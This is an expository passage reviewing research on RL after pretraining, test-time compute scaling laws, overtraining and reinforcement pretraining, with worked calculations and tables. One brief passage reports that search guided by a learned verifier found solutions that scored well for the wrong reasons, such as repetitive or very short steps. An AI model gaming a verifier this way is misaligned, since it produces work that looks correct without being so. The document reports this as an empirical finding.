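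Transformers with 5 million to 1 billion parameters were first pretrained to predict the next token in records of human games played online. Each move took four tokens, and the longest runs used about 52 billion tokens. The models' input was only lists of moves, with no picture of the board.

Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples of reasoning. For each puzzle, a pretrained model proposed several ways the game might continue. The example showed these as branching lines, followed by the best line according to a verifier such as Stockfish, a strong chess program. The resulting models reason by writing chess moves before they choose one, without a separate search program like AlphaGo Zero's.

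Finally, Shen and colleagues trained the models with RL on puzzles that each have a single correct sequence of moves. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. The test set had 1,480 other puzzles at five levels of difficulty. To keep the puzzles out of the pretraining data, they removed every game that passed through a position from the puzzles.

Generating attempts took only a fifth of the RL compute, by the paper's estimate. Each token required 2N FLOP to generate, 2N to compare with a reference copy of the model and 6N to train on. In AlphaGo Zero, generating games took nearly all of the compute, because the program searched before every move that became a training example. The chess models, by contrast, trained on nearly every token they generated during RL.

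### What RL changes in the choice of moves

Shen and colleagues measured the probability a 50-million-parameter model gave each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often brought correct moves into the top three from a probability below 5%, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred.

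One hard puzzle shows both effects. The pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. RL then made the right move the most likely, though another wrong move kept a large share of the probability.

These results are good evidence that RL can do more than reinforce a model's first choice. But a move with a probability below 5% can still appear over repeated attempts. At 3%, it has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and is almost certain to appear in 256. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the model could often already find such a move.

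Shen and colleagues tested whether the power formula above could describe how RL changed the choice of moves. The best single exponent for all positions was 1.35 after 750 steps, and it accounted for only 17% of the change. With a separate exponent for each position, the formula accounted for about half of the change in the median case. RL therefore did not sharpen the move probabilities uniformly. Its effect could still resemble a sharpening of whole answers, because Shen and colleagues averaged over the model's reasoning before testing the formula. As the example with A and B shows, sharpening whole answers can promote a first choice that looked less likely on average.

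RL made both good and bad changes, which helps explain why it did little to raise pass@16. In the 20-million-parameter model, pass@16 rose quickly at first during RL and then more slowly. In larger models it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, while more pretraining continued to raise it.

RL also made the models' written reasoning broader rather than deeper. They considered more candidate moves, included the correct move among them more often, and got better at choosing the best one. The length of the longest line they examined hardly changed, and they still did poorly on continuations of more than five moves.

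### How rare reasoning becomes common

RL can greatly improve a model's performance without teaching it a new method, if the model already knows a good method but rarely uses it. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) showed this with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. A short answer gives only the result, while a long answer gives the running result after each bit, which for 1011 is odd, odd, even, odd.

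A shallow transformer can in principle compute the parity of a string of bits in one pass, but researchers believe that learning to do so from answers that give only the final result takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the string. Answers that show each step are easy to learn from, because each step depends only on the previous result and one more bit. So reasoning tokens can make a task easier to learn even when the network doesn't need the extra depth.

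Tsilivis and colleagues pretrained small transformers on strings of 50 bits, with long answers in a quarter of the examples. The models learned to write correct long answers a quarter of the time and guessed the rest, which makes 62.5% of sampled answers correct. But when they always wrote the most likely next token, they gave short answers and did no better than chance, even after around ten million examples.

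This is because the first token of a long answer could also be a complete short answer. If a fraction p of the examples have long answers, a model that has written this token should continue with probability 2p/(1 + p), which exceeds one half only when p is above one third.

In the simplest form of RL they studied, the model generates answers and then trains on the correct ones. Long answers are always correct and short guesses are correct half the time, so the share of long answers in the next round is

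$$p' = \frac{p}{p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This doubles the odds of a long answer in each round. If 1% of answers start out long, their share passes one third after six rounds. If only one in a million is long, it takes 19 rounds, provided that the model generates enough attempts to produce some long answers. In the experiments with 50 bits, RL on relatively few examples raised the accuracy of the model's most likely answer from chance to 100%, and answers grew from one token to 50. Measured by pass@k, however, RL added almost no new capability.

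The same selection could help explain why answers lengthen during RL in reasoning models, where Ord's split attributes most of the gain to length. The odds of reasoning rather than guessing grow by the ratio of their success rates, so rare reasoning spreads even faster on tasks where a guess almost never works. Networks trained from scratch to multiply two numbers, with written working in only 10% or 25% of the examples, went from almost no correct answers to 100% during RL in some runs. With seven-digit numbers and working in 10% of examples, none of the three runs learned to multiply with written working during pretraining, so RL had nothing to amplify.

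A pretrained language model behaved similarly at first. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, with reasoning in only 5% of the examples. RL quickly raised its performance to match that of a model fine-tuned with reasoning in every example. The first model then kept improving, with solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data, probably by drawing on its original pretraining.

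### How pretraining predicts the result of RL

RL thus depends on what a model brings to it. To measure this dependence, Shen and colleagues ran RL from 36 pretrained chess models of four sizes and fitted a joint scaling law:

$$\text{score} = f(L) + g(N,D)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{10^{20}}$$

The score is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, L is the pretraining loss and C_RL is the compute used for RL. The first term, f(L), is the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and it rises as the loss falls. The second term adds g to the score for each tenfold increase in RL compute. The value of g rises with the logarithm of the number of parameters, N, and of the number of pretraining tokens, D.

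Pretraining loss predicted the score after RL very well. At 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, the correlation between the models' ranking by loss and their ranking by score was 0.99. Pretraining and RL were also complements, since more pretraining made later RL more productive. Ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute by about 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on which models the fit included. Larger models also gained more from additional RL, but this effect was smaller.

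The law is a straight-line approximation to an S-curve, so it can't show where RL stops helping. Shen and colleagues could estimate a ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter models, because the others weren't trained for long enough. With unlimited RL, the projected pass@1 of these models ranged from 12% to 47%, and it was higher for those with lower pretraining loss. At this size, more RL apparently could not make up for poor pretraining.

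Shen and colleagues predicted each run from the others, with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. When they left out every run of the largest size, 680 million parameters, the error for that size was nearly 5 points, and predictions for much larger models are less reliable still.

Shen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside chess, using a language model of about 1 billion parameters pretrained mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 versions from different points in pretraining, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. Versions with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining again improved faster. Loss fell as tokens increased because all the versions came from one run, so the test can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of more tokens. It also can't show how best to balance model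 size and data, since all the versions were the same size.

### Dividing the compute

When the total compute budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because a weak model earns few rewards and so has little to learn from in RL. As the budget grows, further pretraining brings smaller gains, and a larger share should go to RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% over the range that Shen and colleagues measured. Under their fitted law, which also optimizes model size, the best share was about 20% when the best size was 50 million parameters and about 28% when it was 680 million. Shares somewhat above or below the best one gave almost the same score, so the upward trend is more certain than the exact percentages.

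These shares apply to a single attempt. Moving compute from RL to pretraining often improved pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. A developer who expects to sample many attempts and has a good verifier therefore has reason to give pretraining a larger share of compute.

Including RL in the budget hardly changed the best way to split pretraining compute between model size and tokens. Shen and colleagues found no systematic difference between the best number of pretraining tokens and the Chinchilla-optimal number, meaning the one that minimises loss for the same pretraining compute. In chess, this isn't always 20 tokens per parameter. Over most of the range they studied, the optimum was a smaller model trained on more tokens, though the optimal ratio moved closer to 20 as compute grew.

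The form of the law makes this result likely. Near 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, the second term is close to zero, so the predicted score depends on pretraining almost entirely through the loss, and the split that minimises loss also gives the best predicted score. But the law's predictions closely matched the best results of the runs, and even before RL, the splits that minimised loss gave nearly the best puzzle scores. In these experiments, planning for RL did not justify changing the balance of model size and data, which is the mildest change to pretraining.

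The percentages could be different for language, because the chess models use only 81 different tokens, need no knowledge of the world and have every puzzle answer graded exactly. Shen and colleagues present the percentages as a description of this controlled setting, not as forecasts for language models. An error in how the fine-tuned models handled long inputs also especially hurt the smaller ones, which may have affected comparisons between sizes.

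Their budget also covers only training, so it leaves out the fact that a smaller model needs less compute to run. Under Train-to-Test scaling laws, which also count the compute for repeated attempts at inference, the best choice is instead to overtrain a smaller model.

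## Train-to-Test scaling laws: model size when every question gets many attempts

The simplest way to plan for heavy use is to add its compute to the training budget before choosing a model's size. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss that a developer wants and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its lifetime:

$$\min_{N,D}\; 6ND + 2ND_{\text{inf}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(N,D)=\ell$$

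D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process during inference, and ℓ is the target loss. If D_inf is zero, the Chinchilla-optimal model is best. As D_inf grows, overtraining a smaller model becomes better.

Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla's loss and expects 36 trillion tokens of use, a year of OpenAI's traffic by Altman's figure. With the corrected constants, the best model has about 26 billion parameters and trains on about 7 trillion tokens. Training and a year of use then take 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 5.6 × 10²⁴ for Chinchilla. Sardana and colleagues also found savings with the original constants. They calculated that, with 10 trillion tokens of use, a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data would match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-optimal model with 28% less compute.

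Smaller models are even more attractive when we count money instead of FLOP, because chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and 1% in generation. Under these assumptions, a Chinchilla-optimal model with 70 billion parameters that will process 2 trillion tokens uses only 1.3% more FLOP than the best choice but costs 36% more. Repeated sampling should narrow this gap by making generation more efficient, since chips can process many attempts at the same question at once.

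All of this depends on small models continuing to improve when trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. To check this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, and at up to 1,000 for the larger ones. But it fell more slowly than the Chinchilla formula predicts if the formula is fitted only to runs with ordinary token-to-parameter ratios, so that fit overestimates the benefit of overtraining.

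### More attempts or a larger model

In that analysis, tokens generated during inference only add to the compute required, but with repeated sampling they also raise the chance of a right answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested whether a small model with extra inference could beat a model about 14 times larger that answered once. They fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own wrong answers and trained a verifier to score each step of a solution. The questions were competition problems from the MATH benchmark.

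How much extra inference the small model can use for the same total compute depends on the expected traffic. If the larger model has M times the parameters and both train on the same text, the small model can use

$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

times its normal inference compute, where R is the number of tokens generated over the model's lifetime divided by the number of pretraining tokens. With M = 14, that is about 258 times as much when R is 0.16, but only 16 times as much when R is 22. At low traffic, the compute saved in training goes a long way because there are few questions to spend it on.

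The small model usually did better on easy and medium questions, especially at low traffic, while the larger model usually did better on hard questions and at high traffic. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no amount of extra inference helped much. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not interchangeable one for one.

Heavy use therefore favoured the larger model in Snell and colleagues' comparison, but it favours smaller models in Sardana and colleagues' analysis. The results are compatible because Sardana and colleagues trained the small model for longer, until it matched the large one, while Snell and colleagues trained both on the same data. The obvious next step was to overtrain the small model and give it more attempts.

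### Adding attempts to the Chinchilla formula

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, took this step with what they call Train-to-Test scaling laws. They chose the model size N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k together, under two separate limits:

$$6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \qquad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}$$

C_inf is the inference compute available for each token of an answer, summed over all attempts. If every model writes answers of the same length, C_inf works as a budget per question.

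Their first version adds one term to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L(N,D,k)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+\frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

Here L is the average of −log(pass@k) over a set of test questions. With one attempt, this is the model's loss on the correct answers. The new term is a penalty for having only k attempts, and it shrinks as k grows. Earlier work found that a power law of this form fits repeated sampling well.

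A model that uses its whole inference budget gets k = C_inf/2N attempts, so the new term becomes

$$G\left(\frac{2N}{C_{\text{inf}}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

which grows with N. The data penalty also grows with N, because a larger model can train on fewer tokens for the same compute. Only the size penalty falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best size:

$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}=\beta\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+\gamma\frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

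Without the last term, this is the Chinchilla optimum, where adding a few parameters reduces the size penalty as much as it increases the data penalty. The last term adds a further penalty for parameters, so the best model is smaller than the Chinchilla optimum and trains on more tokens.

The table shows the effect for Chinchilla's training budget. It uses the corrected Chinchilla constants and, for illustration, invented values of G = 0.2 and γ = 0.5. The inference budget is 140 billion FLOP, enough for one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model.

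| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Attempts | Size penalty | Data penalty | Sampling penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 20 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 17.5 billion | 320 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 4.4 billion | 5,120 | 16 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The best size under these assumptions is about 11 billion parameters, with about 800 tokens per parameter.

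The same formula explains why Shen and colleagues found no reason in their chess experiments to change the balance of model size and data. They scored their models on a single attempt and did not count the extra compute that larger models use per attempt. If every model gets the same k, the sampling penalty is a constant and drops out of the derivative, leaving the Chinchilla optimum unchanged. Repeated sampling shifts the optimum towards smaller models only when the compute budget includes inference.

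A larger inference budget doesn't always favour a smaller model. In the example, increasing the inference budget tenfold moves the best size back up to about 27 billion parameters, because every model then gets so many attempts that the sampling penalty matters less. Roberts and colleagues found that the best amount of overtraining was fairly stable across the inference budgets they tried.

Roberts and colleagues take the training budget and the inference budget as given, so their laws don't determine how to divide compute between the two. Their laws also leave out the number of questions, whereas in Sardana and colleagues' formula the worthwhile amount of overtraining depends on it.

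### Predicting accuracy directly

Roberts and colleagues' second version predicts pass@k directly. Predicting a model's average accuracy on one attempt, p, and putting it into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would overestimate the benefit of more attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another never. Its average accuracy is 25%, so the formula gives a 94% chance of success within ten attempts. But the model will almost certainly solve the first problem in ten attempts and will never solve the second, so its pass@10 is about 50%.

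The prediction therefore has to include how much the success rate varies between questions. Roberts and colleagues described this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1. They used the Chinchilla formula to predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, then used the loss to predict the average success rate and the spread around it. They averaged pass@k over the resulting distribution to get the expected score.

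Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters and roughly 50 million to 120 billion training tokens. They took 85 of the models from an earlier scaling study and trained the other 21 to cover the overtrained range. Under both versions, the optimal model was much smaller than under the Chinchilla rule, and it was smallest under the accuracy-based version.

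They extended these forecasts to training budgets of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest in their data, which is too far for the exact sizes to be reliable. In a more informative test, they fitted both versions to the 85 existing models alone and predicted the performance of the overtrained ones. The loss-based version had an average relative error of 2.8% and the accuracy-based version 8.4%. Both somewhat overestimated the models' performance, which is consistent with Sardana and colleagues' finding that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of data to model size overestimate the benefit of extra data.

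### Twenty-seven attempts against one

The most direct evidence comes from comparing models with the same training compute, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the same inference budget, 2 × 10⁹ FLOP. A 37-million-parameter model uses 7.4 × 10⁷ FLOP per token, so the budget allows about 27 attempts. A 901-million-parameter model uses 1.8 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, so the budget allows about one attempt.

Roberts and colleagues found that the best overtrained model outperformed the best model under ordinary Chinchilla scaling on each of eight tasks. The table shows five of the tasks, with the number of attempts calculated from each model's size.

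| Task | Overtrained model | Attempts | pass@k | Chinchilla model | Attempts | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 37 million | 27 | 49.9% | 455 million | 2.2 | 27.3% |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 37 million | 27 | 57.9% | 901 million | 1.1 | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge | 84 million | 12 | 14.6% | 901 million | 1.1 | 5.8% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 37 million | 27 | 1.2% | 611 million | 1.6 | 0.22% |
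| ARC-Easy (school science) | 149 million | 6.7 | 0.14% | 611 million | 1.6 | 0.07% |

The amount of overtraining is extreme. At this training budget, the 37-million-parameter model trains on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter.

On five of the eight tasks, the comparison model had 901 million parameters. By the usual formula, its training budget covers only 4.7 billion tokens, or about 5 per parameter instead of the 20 its label implies. A model closer to 20 tokens per parameter would have had about half as many parameters and two attempts instead of one, so the gap on those tasks might have been smaller. On LAMBADA, the comparison model did have about 20 tokens per parameter, and it still lost clearly.

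With a fixed inference budget, more training compute did not always improve the performance of Chinchilla-optimal models. These models grow with the training budget, so the same inference compute allows fewer attempts. Models chosen by the Train-to-Test laws kept improving as training compute increased.

### What the scores measure

ARC-Easy normally offers four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%. The scores here are far below that because Roberts and colleagues calculated pass@k from the probability that a model gives to the exact text of the correct answer, without letting it choose from a list. A correct answer in different words therefore does not count.

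This makes the near-zero scores hard to interpret. On ARC-Easy, the overtrained model scored twice as high as the other model, but that meant succeeding on about one question in 700 instead of one in 1,400. When success is this rare, pass@k is roughly k times the chance of success on one attempt. The overtrained model had four times as many attempts and only twice the score, so its advantage came from the extra attempts, each of which was about half as likely to succeed as one of the other model's.

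Pass@k also assumes a perfect verifier, but answers to most of these tasks are hard to verify. For example, a verifier can't check which word ends a passage, or whether Cairo is the capital of Egypt, unless it already has the answer. The results apply more naturally to programming and formal proof, but Roberts and colleagues did not test those.

A rough calculation shows that a small amount of verifier error would eliminate the advantage. If every LAMBADA question were equally hard, the table's scores would imply that the 37-million-parameter model succeeds on 2.5% of attempts and the 455-million-parameter model on 13.5%. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones, and the system returns the first accepted answer.

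| Wrong answers accepted | 37 million parameters, 27 attempts | 455 million parameters, 2.2 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 27% |
| 5% | 30% | 27% |
| 10% | 20% | 26% |

With 27 attempts, the small model produces many more wrong answers, and the verifier might wrongly accept any of them. At a false acceptance rate of 10%, the larger model is better. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the rate at which the two models perform equally well would differ, but repeated sampling from a weak model needs a more accurate verifier than one or two attempts from a stronger model.

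Snell and colleagues saw a real verifier fail in this way. On easy questions, search guided by their learned verifier did worse as they gave it more attempts. The search had begun to find solutions that scored well for the wrong reasons. Some ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

### When more attempts make answers worse

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studies imperfect verifiers in a model simple enough to solve exactly. A linear rule (the teacher) determines the correct numerical answer to each question. A second linear model learns the rule from noisy examples and samples k predictions for each new question. A judge with its own version of the rule gives higher scores to predictions closer to that version's answer, and the system picks one at random, with higher-scoring predictions more likely to be chosen.

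If the judge's rule is close to the teacher's, more predictions always reduce the error. If it is far enough off, the error falls at first and then rises, so there is a best number of predictions. Even a poor judge can reject the worst of a few predictions, but among many, some prediction will fit the judge's incorrect rule almost exactly. Choosing less strictly by score can help because it reduces the influence of the judge's errors.

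When a perfect judge always picks the top-scoring of k random predictions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k². The distance between the closest prediction and the truth is typically proportional to 1/k, and the error is the square of that distance. Doubling k cuts the error to a quarter. When training data is already ample, more data barely reduces the error, so sampling is the better use of extra compute. This advantage shrinks as the examples become noisier, which Halder and Pehlevan treat as making the task harder.

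The result is weaker evidence for the value of sampling than it first seems. With ample data, nearly all of the error in a single prediction is random noise added when the system draws it, and averaging several predictions would remove most of that noise without a judge. Language models have no equally simple way to average written solutions, although majority voting is similar for short answers. The calculation also compares attempts with training examples rather than with FLOP, and it does not vary model size.

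Halder and Pehlevan's experiments with language models matched the main prediction. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics questions, and a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers. Accuracy peaked at a finite number of attempts. With a specialised verifier that checked each step of a solution, error kept falling almost steadily, but more slowly than 1/k².

### Long reasoning and waiting time

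The Train-to-Test experiments used short answers without a chain of thought, whereas most heavy inference in reasoning models goes into long chains. A smaller model could write a longer chain for the same compute, but the formula's sampling term, G/k^γ, describes independent attempts, and no other term covers how well a model of a given size can use more reasoning. Snell and colleagues found that revising answers in sequence worked slightly better than the same number of parallel attempts, which suggests that sequential reasoning would need a different term.

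Long chains are limited by waiting time as well as compute. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with majority voting on MATH-500, using a 32-billion-parameter model. Longer reasoning reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens, but parallel attempts could reach it up to 1.6 times faster. A developer who cares about waiting time may therefore choose many attempts even when one long chain would take less compute.

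Inference can also repeat work across questions. The Berkeley thesis *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* lists this, along with longer waiting times, as one of the main drawbacks of moving compute to inference. It proposes doing some of the work in advance for the kinds of question a developer expects. The Train-to-Test laws don't include this option because they treat every question as new.

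### The cost of overtraining

Developers were overtraining small models long before these results. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on about 2 trillion tokens, or 286 per parameter, which is about 14 times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. (An appendix by Roberts and colleagues gives the multiple as about 290, apparently confusing it with tokens per parameter.) Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, reached about 94 times the optimal ratio.

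A model that has trained for this long may be harder to improve afterwards. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and only about as well as one trained on half as many tokens (1.5 trillion).

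To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and a change of the same size destroys more of what an overtrained model learned earlier. A lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the weights at each step) reduces the damage but can limit how much the model learns from fine-tuning.

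Springer and colleagues did not see the problem in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but model size may not be the reason. OLMo-1B got worse beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and the larger models were trained on at most about 430. If this ratio determines when the problem appears, a 7-billion-parameter model would show it only after about 17 trillion tokens.

The 37-million-parameter model in the Train-to-Test experiments is well into this range, so Roberts and colleagues repeated their comparison after fine-tuning on three of the tasks. The best balance moved back towards larger models, but stayed well short of the Chinchilla rule. When they fine-tuned only on the answers, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% on SciQ and the model it was compared with scored 57.6%. On ARC-Easy the scores were 8.2% and 3.4%. Fine-tuning raised the SciQ scores well above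 zero, which makes this result more convincing than the one for base models.

Neither paper tested RL, which modern reasoning models depend on. Shen and colleagues' language model improved more during RL the longer it had been pretrained, but they stopped pretraining at 200 tokens per parameter. It is unknown whether a model pretrained on thousands of tokens per parameter still responds well to RL, which is important for anyone who plans to build a small reasoning model this way.

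### Fine-tuning for many attempts

A developer who knows how many attempts each question will get can also change the post-training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct answer on every question, even where that probability is already 50% and at least one of a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) instead directly optimises the result of the planned sampling strategy.

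For N attempts with a perfect verifier (N here is the number of attempts, not of parameters), the probability to raise is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. By the chain rule, the gradient of its logarithm is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

$$w=\frac{Np(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^{N}}$$

With 64 attempts, w is 0.97 when p is 0.1%, 0.72 when p is 1%, 0.13 when p is 5%, and almost zero when p is 50%. Training therefore concentrates on questions that the model would probably miss in all 64 attempts. Calculating w takes almost no extra compute, because fine-tuning already calculates p.

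Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on MATH, using only the final answers, and varied the number of attempts they planned for. The standard errors are about 2 points.

| Attempts planned for | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8% | 37.9% | 59.8% |
| 4 | 15.2% | 39.9% | 63.8% |
| 16 | 14.5% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 64 | 13.5% | 38.7% | 67.6% |

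Planning for 64 attempts raised the score by 7.8 points at 64 attempts and lowered it by 2.3 at one, a loss that matters little if the verifier is good. The best weights therefore depend on how people will use the model. This is relevant to Yue and colleagues' finding that RL can lower a model's score at large numbers of attempts, since their RL rewarded each attempt separately. Ousherovitch and Tewari derived a similar weight for RL, N(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, which also puts less emphasis on questions the model already solves often.

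The gains were much smaller without a verifier. For majority voting, they derived different weights, which emphasise questions where the correct answer is close to winning the vote. The score with 64 votes rose from 23.9% to at most 26.2%, a gain little larger than the standard error.

The method changes only the post-training objective to suit the planned inference, but it could still affect which model size is best to pretrain. When N is 1, w is always 1 and the method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning, so a large model whose inference budget allows only one attempt gains nothing from it. A small model that gets 27 attempts could gain several points. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned all their models in the ordinary way, so they may have underestimated the advantage of small models after fine-tuning when an accurate verifier is available.

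## Reinforcement pretraining: thinking before predicting the next token

Planning for many attempts changed the best model size and the post-training objective, but in pretraining the model still learned by predicting each token directly. Reinforcement pretraining changes the pretraining objective too. The model reads the start of an ordinary document, writes a thought (a chain of reasoning about what comes next), and then predicts the continuation. RL makes the thoughts that led to good predictions more likely.

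The main attraction of reinforcement pretraining is that ordinary text can supply so many questions. RL on mathematics or programming needs problems whose answers a verifier can check, and these are scarce compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. But any document can supply questions about what comes next, with the answers already in the text, and some of these are worth thinking about. If a textbook reads "17 × 24 =", its author did a calculation that isn't on the page, and a model that does the calculation first can predict the next token much more easily.

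### Quiet-STaR: a thought after every token

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) was the forerunner of these methods. An earlier method, STaR, had a model reason about a fixed set of questions and trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Quiet-STaR extended this idea to any text.

The model generates several thoughts after every token of a passage, at all positions in parallel. A small added network then mixes the predictions made with and without the thought, so that useless thoughts early in training do little harm to the predictions. Each thought's score depends on how likely it makes the next few true tokens, compared with the average for the other thoughts at that position. Zelikman and colleagues looked several tokens ahead because the exact next word often has little to do with the reasoning.

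Quiet-STaR started from Mistral 7B, an already pretrained model, and continued its training on web pages. Without any training on the test questions, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Longer thoughts gave larger gains, and thoughts helped most with tokens that were hard to predict.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that thinking would not help a model that already predicted text as well as possible. It can help real models because they have a limited number of layers and are imperfectly trained.

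### Reinforcement Pre-Training: a reward for the right token

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. At each position used for training, the model writes eight chains of thought, each ending in a prediction. A prediction earns 1 if it exactly matches the text that follows and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. Because most tokens are easy to guess, the method uses a small model to find the positions where the next token is uncertain, and it trains only on those.

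Training started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was already a reasoning model. The training text was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. Training ran for 1,000 steps of 256 positions each, or 256,000 predicted tokens, about as many as in a long novel. Each response could be up to 8,192 tokens long, so the model may have written as many as 17 billion tokens to make those predictions. Generating and training on that many tokens would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

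Before training, thinking made the predictions far worse. On the easiest of three test sets, the starting model predicted 41.6% of tokens correctly when it immediately picked the most likely one, and 3.3% when it reasoned first. After training, it reached 45.1% with reasoning. Most of this improvement recovered the accuracy lost by reasoning first, and the gain over the starting model's immediate predictions was 3.5 points.

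The trained model was as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter model that predicts without thinking first. But the larger model needs only about 2.3 times as much compute per token as the smaller one does without thinking, whereas even a 500-token thought takes hundreds of times as much. Thinking before every token is a very inefficient way to predict text, so the method is worthwhile only if what the model learns carries over to other tasks.

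The training also improved results somewhat on other tests. When the model was allowed to reason, its score rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Dong and colleagues emphasise that their model beat the 32-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, by 71.1% to 56.5%. However, the larger model had to answer without reasoning, and the 14-billion-parameter starting model already beat it by 12 points when allowed to reason.

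Dong and colleagues also continued ordinary next-token training on the same text. This lowered the starting model's score on a set of 200 reasoning problems from 51.2% to 10.7%, while reinforcement pretraining raised it to 56.3%. The drop shows that ordinary training on short human solutions can badly damage a reasoning model, but the two methods weren't compared at equal compute, since reinforcement pretraining used far more. Ordinary RL on the final answers to the same competition problems would have been a more demanding baseline. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points if the model answers each one once.

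### RLP: a reward for raising the probability

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, scored the probability of the true token instead of a single guess. For a thought c before the true token x, the reward is

$$r(c)=\log p(x\mid \text{text},c)-\log \bar p(x\mid \text{text})$$

The first term uses the probability the model gives the true token after writing the thought. The second uses the probability given by a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights, without a thought. If the thought raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 0.5 − log 0.2, or about 0.92 with natural logarithms. If the thought lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69.

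The algorithm then compares thoughts about the same token. It subtracts the group's average reward from each thought's reward and multiplies the difference by a small correction factor, which is 4/3 for a group of four.

| Probability after the thought | Reward | Value used for training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.21 |
| 0.1 | −0.69 | −1.13 |

Training makes the first two thoughts more likely and the last two less likely. The no-thought baseline has no effect on this step. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.2, every reward would rise by 0.69 and so would the average, so the last column would not change. RLP's reward therefore has nearly the same effect on training as Quiet-STaR's. Hatamizadeh and colleagues nevertheless found average scores ranging from 38.8% to 39.5% when they varied how slowly the baseline was updated. Those differences are noise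 if their code follows the published algorithm.

RLP uses the true next token to score each thought, and adjusts the weights only through the thought's tokens. It does not include the ordinary next-token loss.

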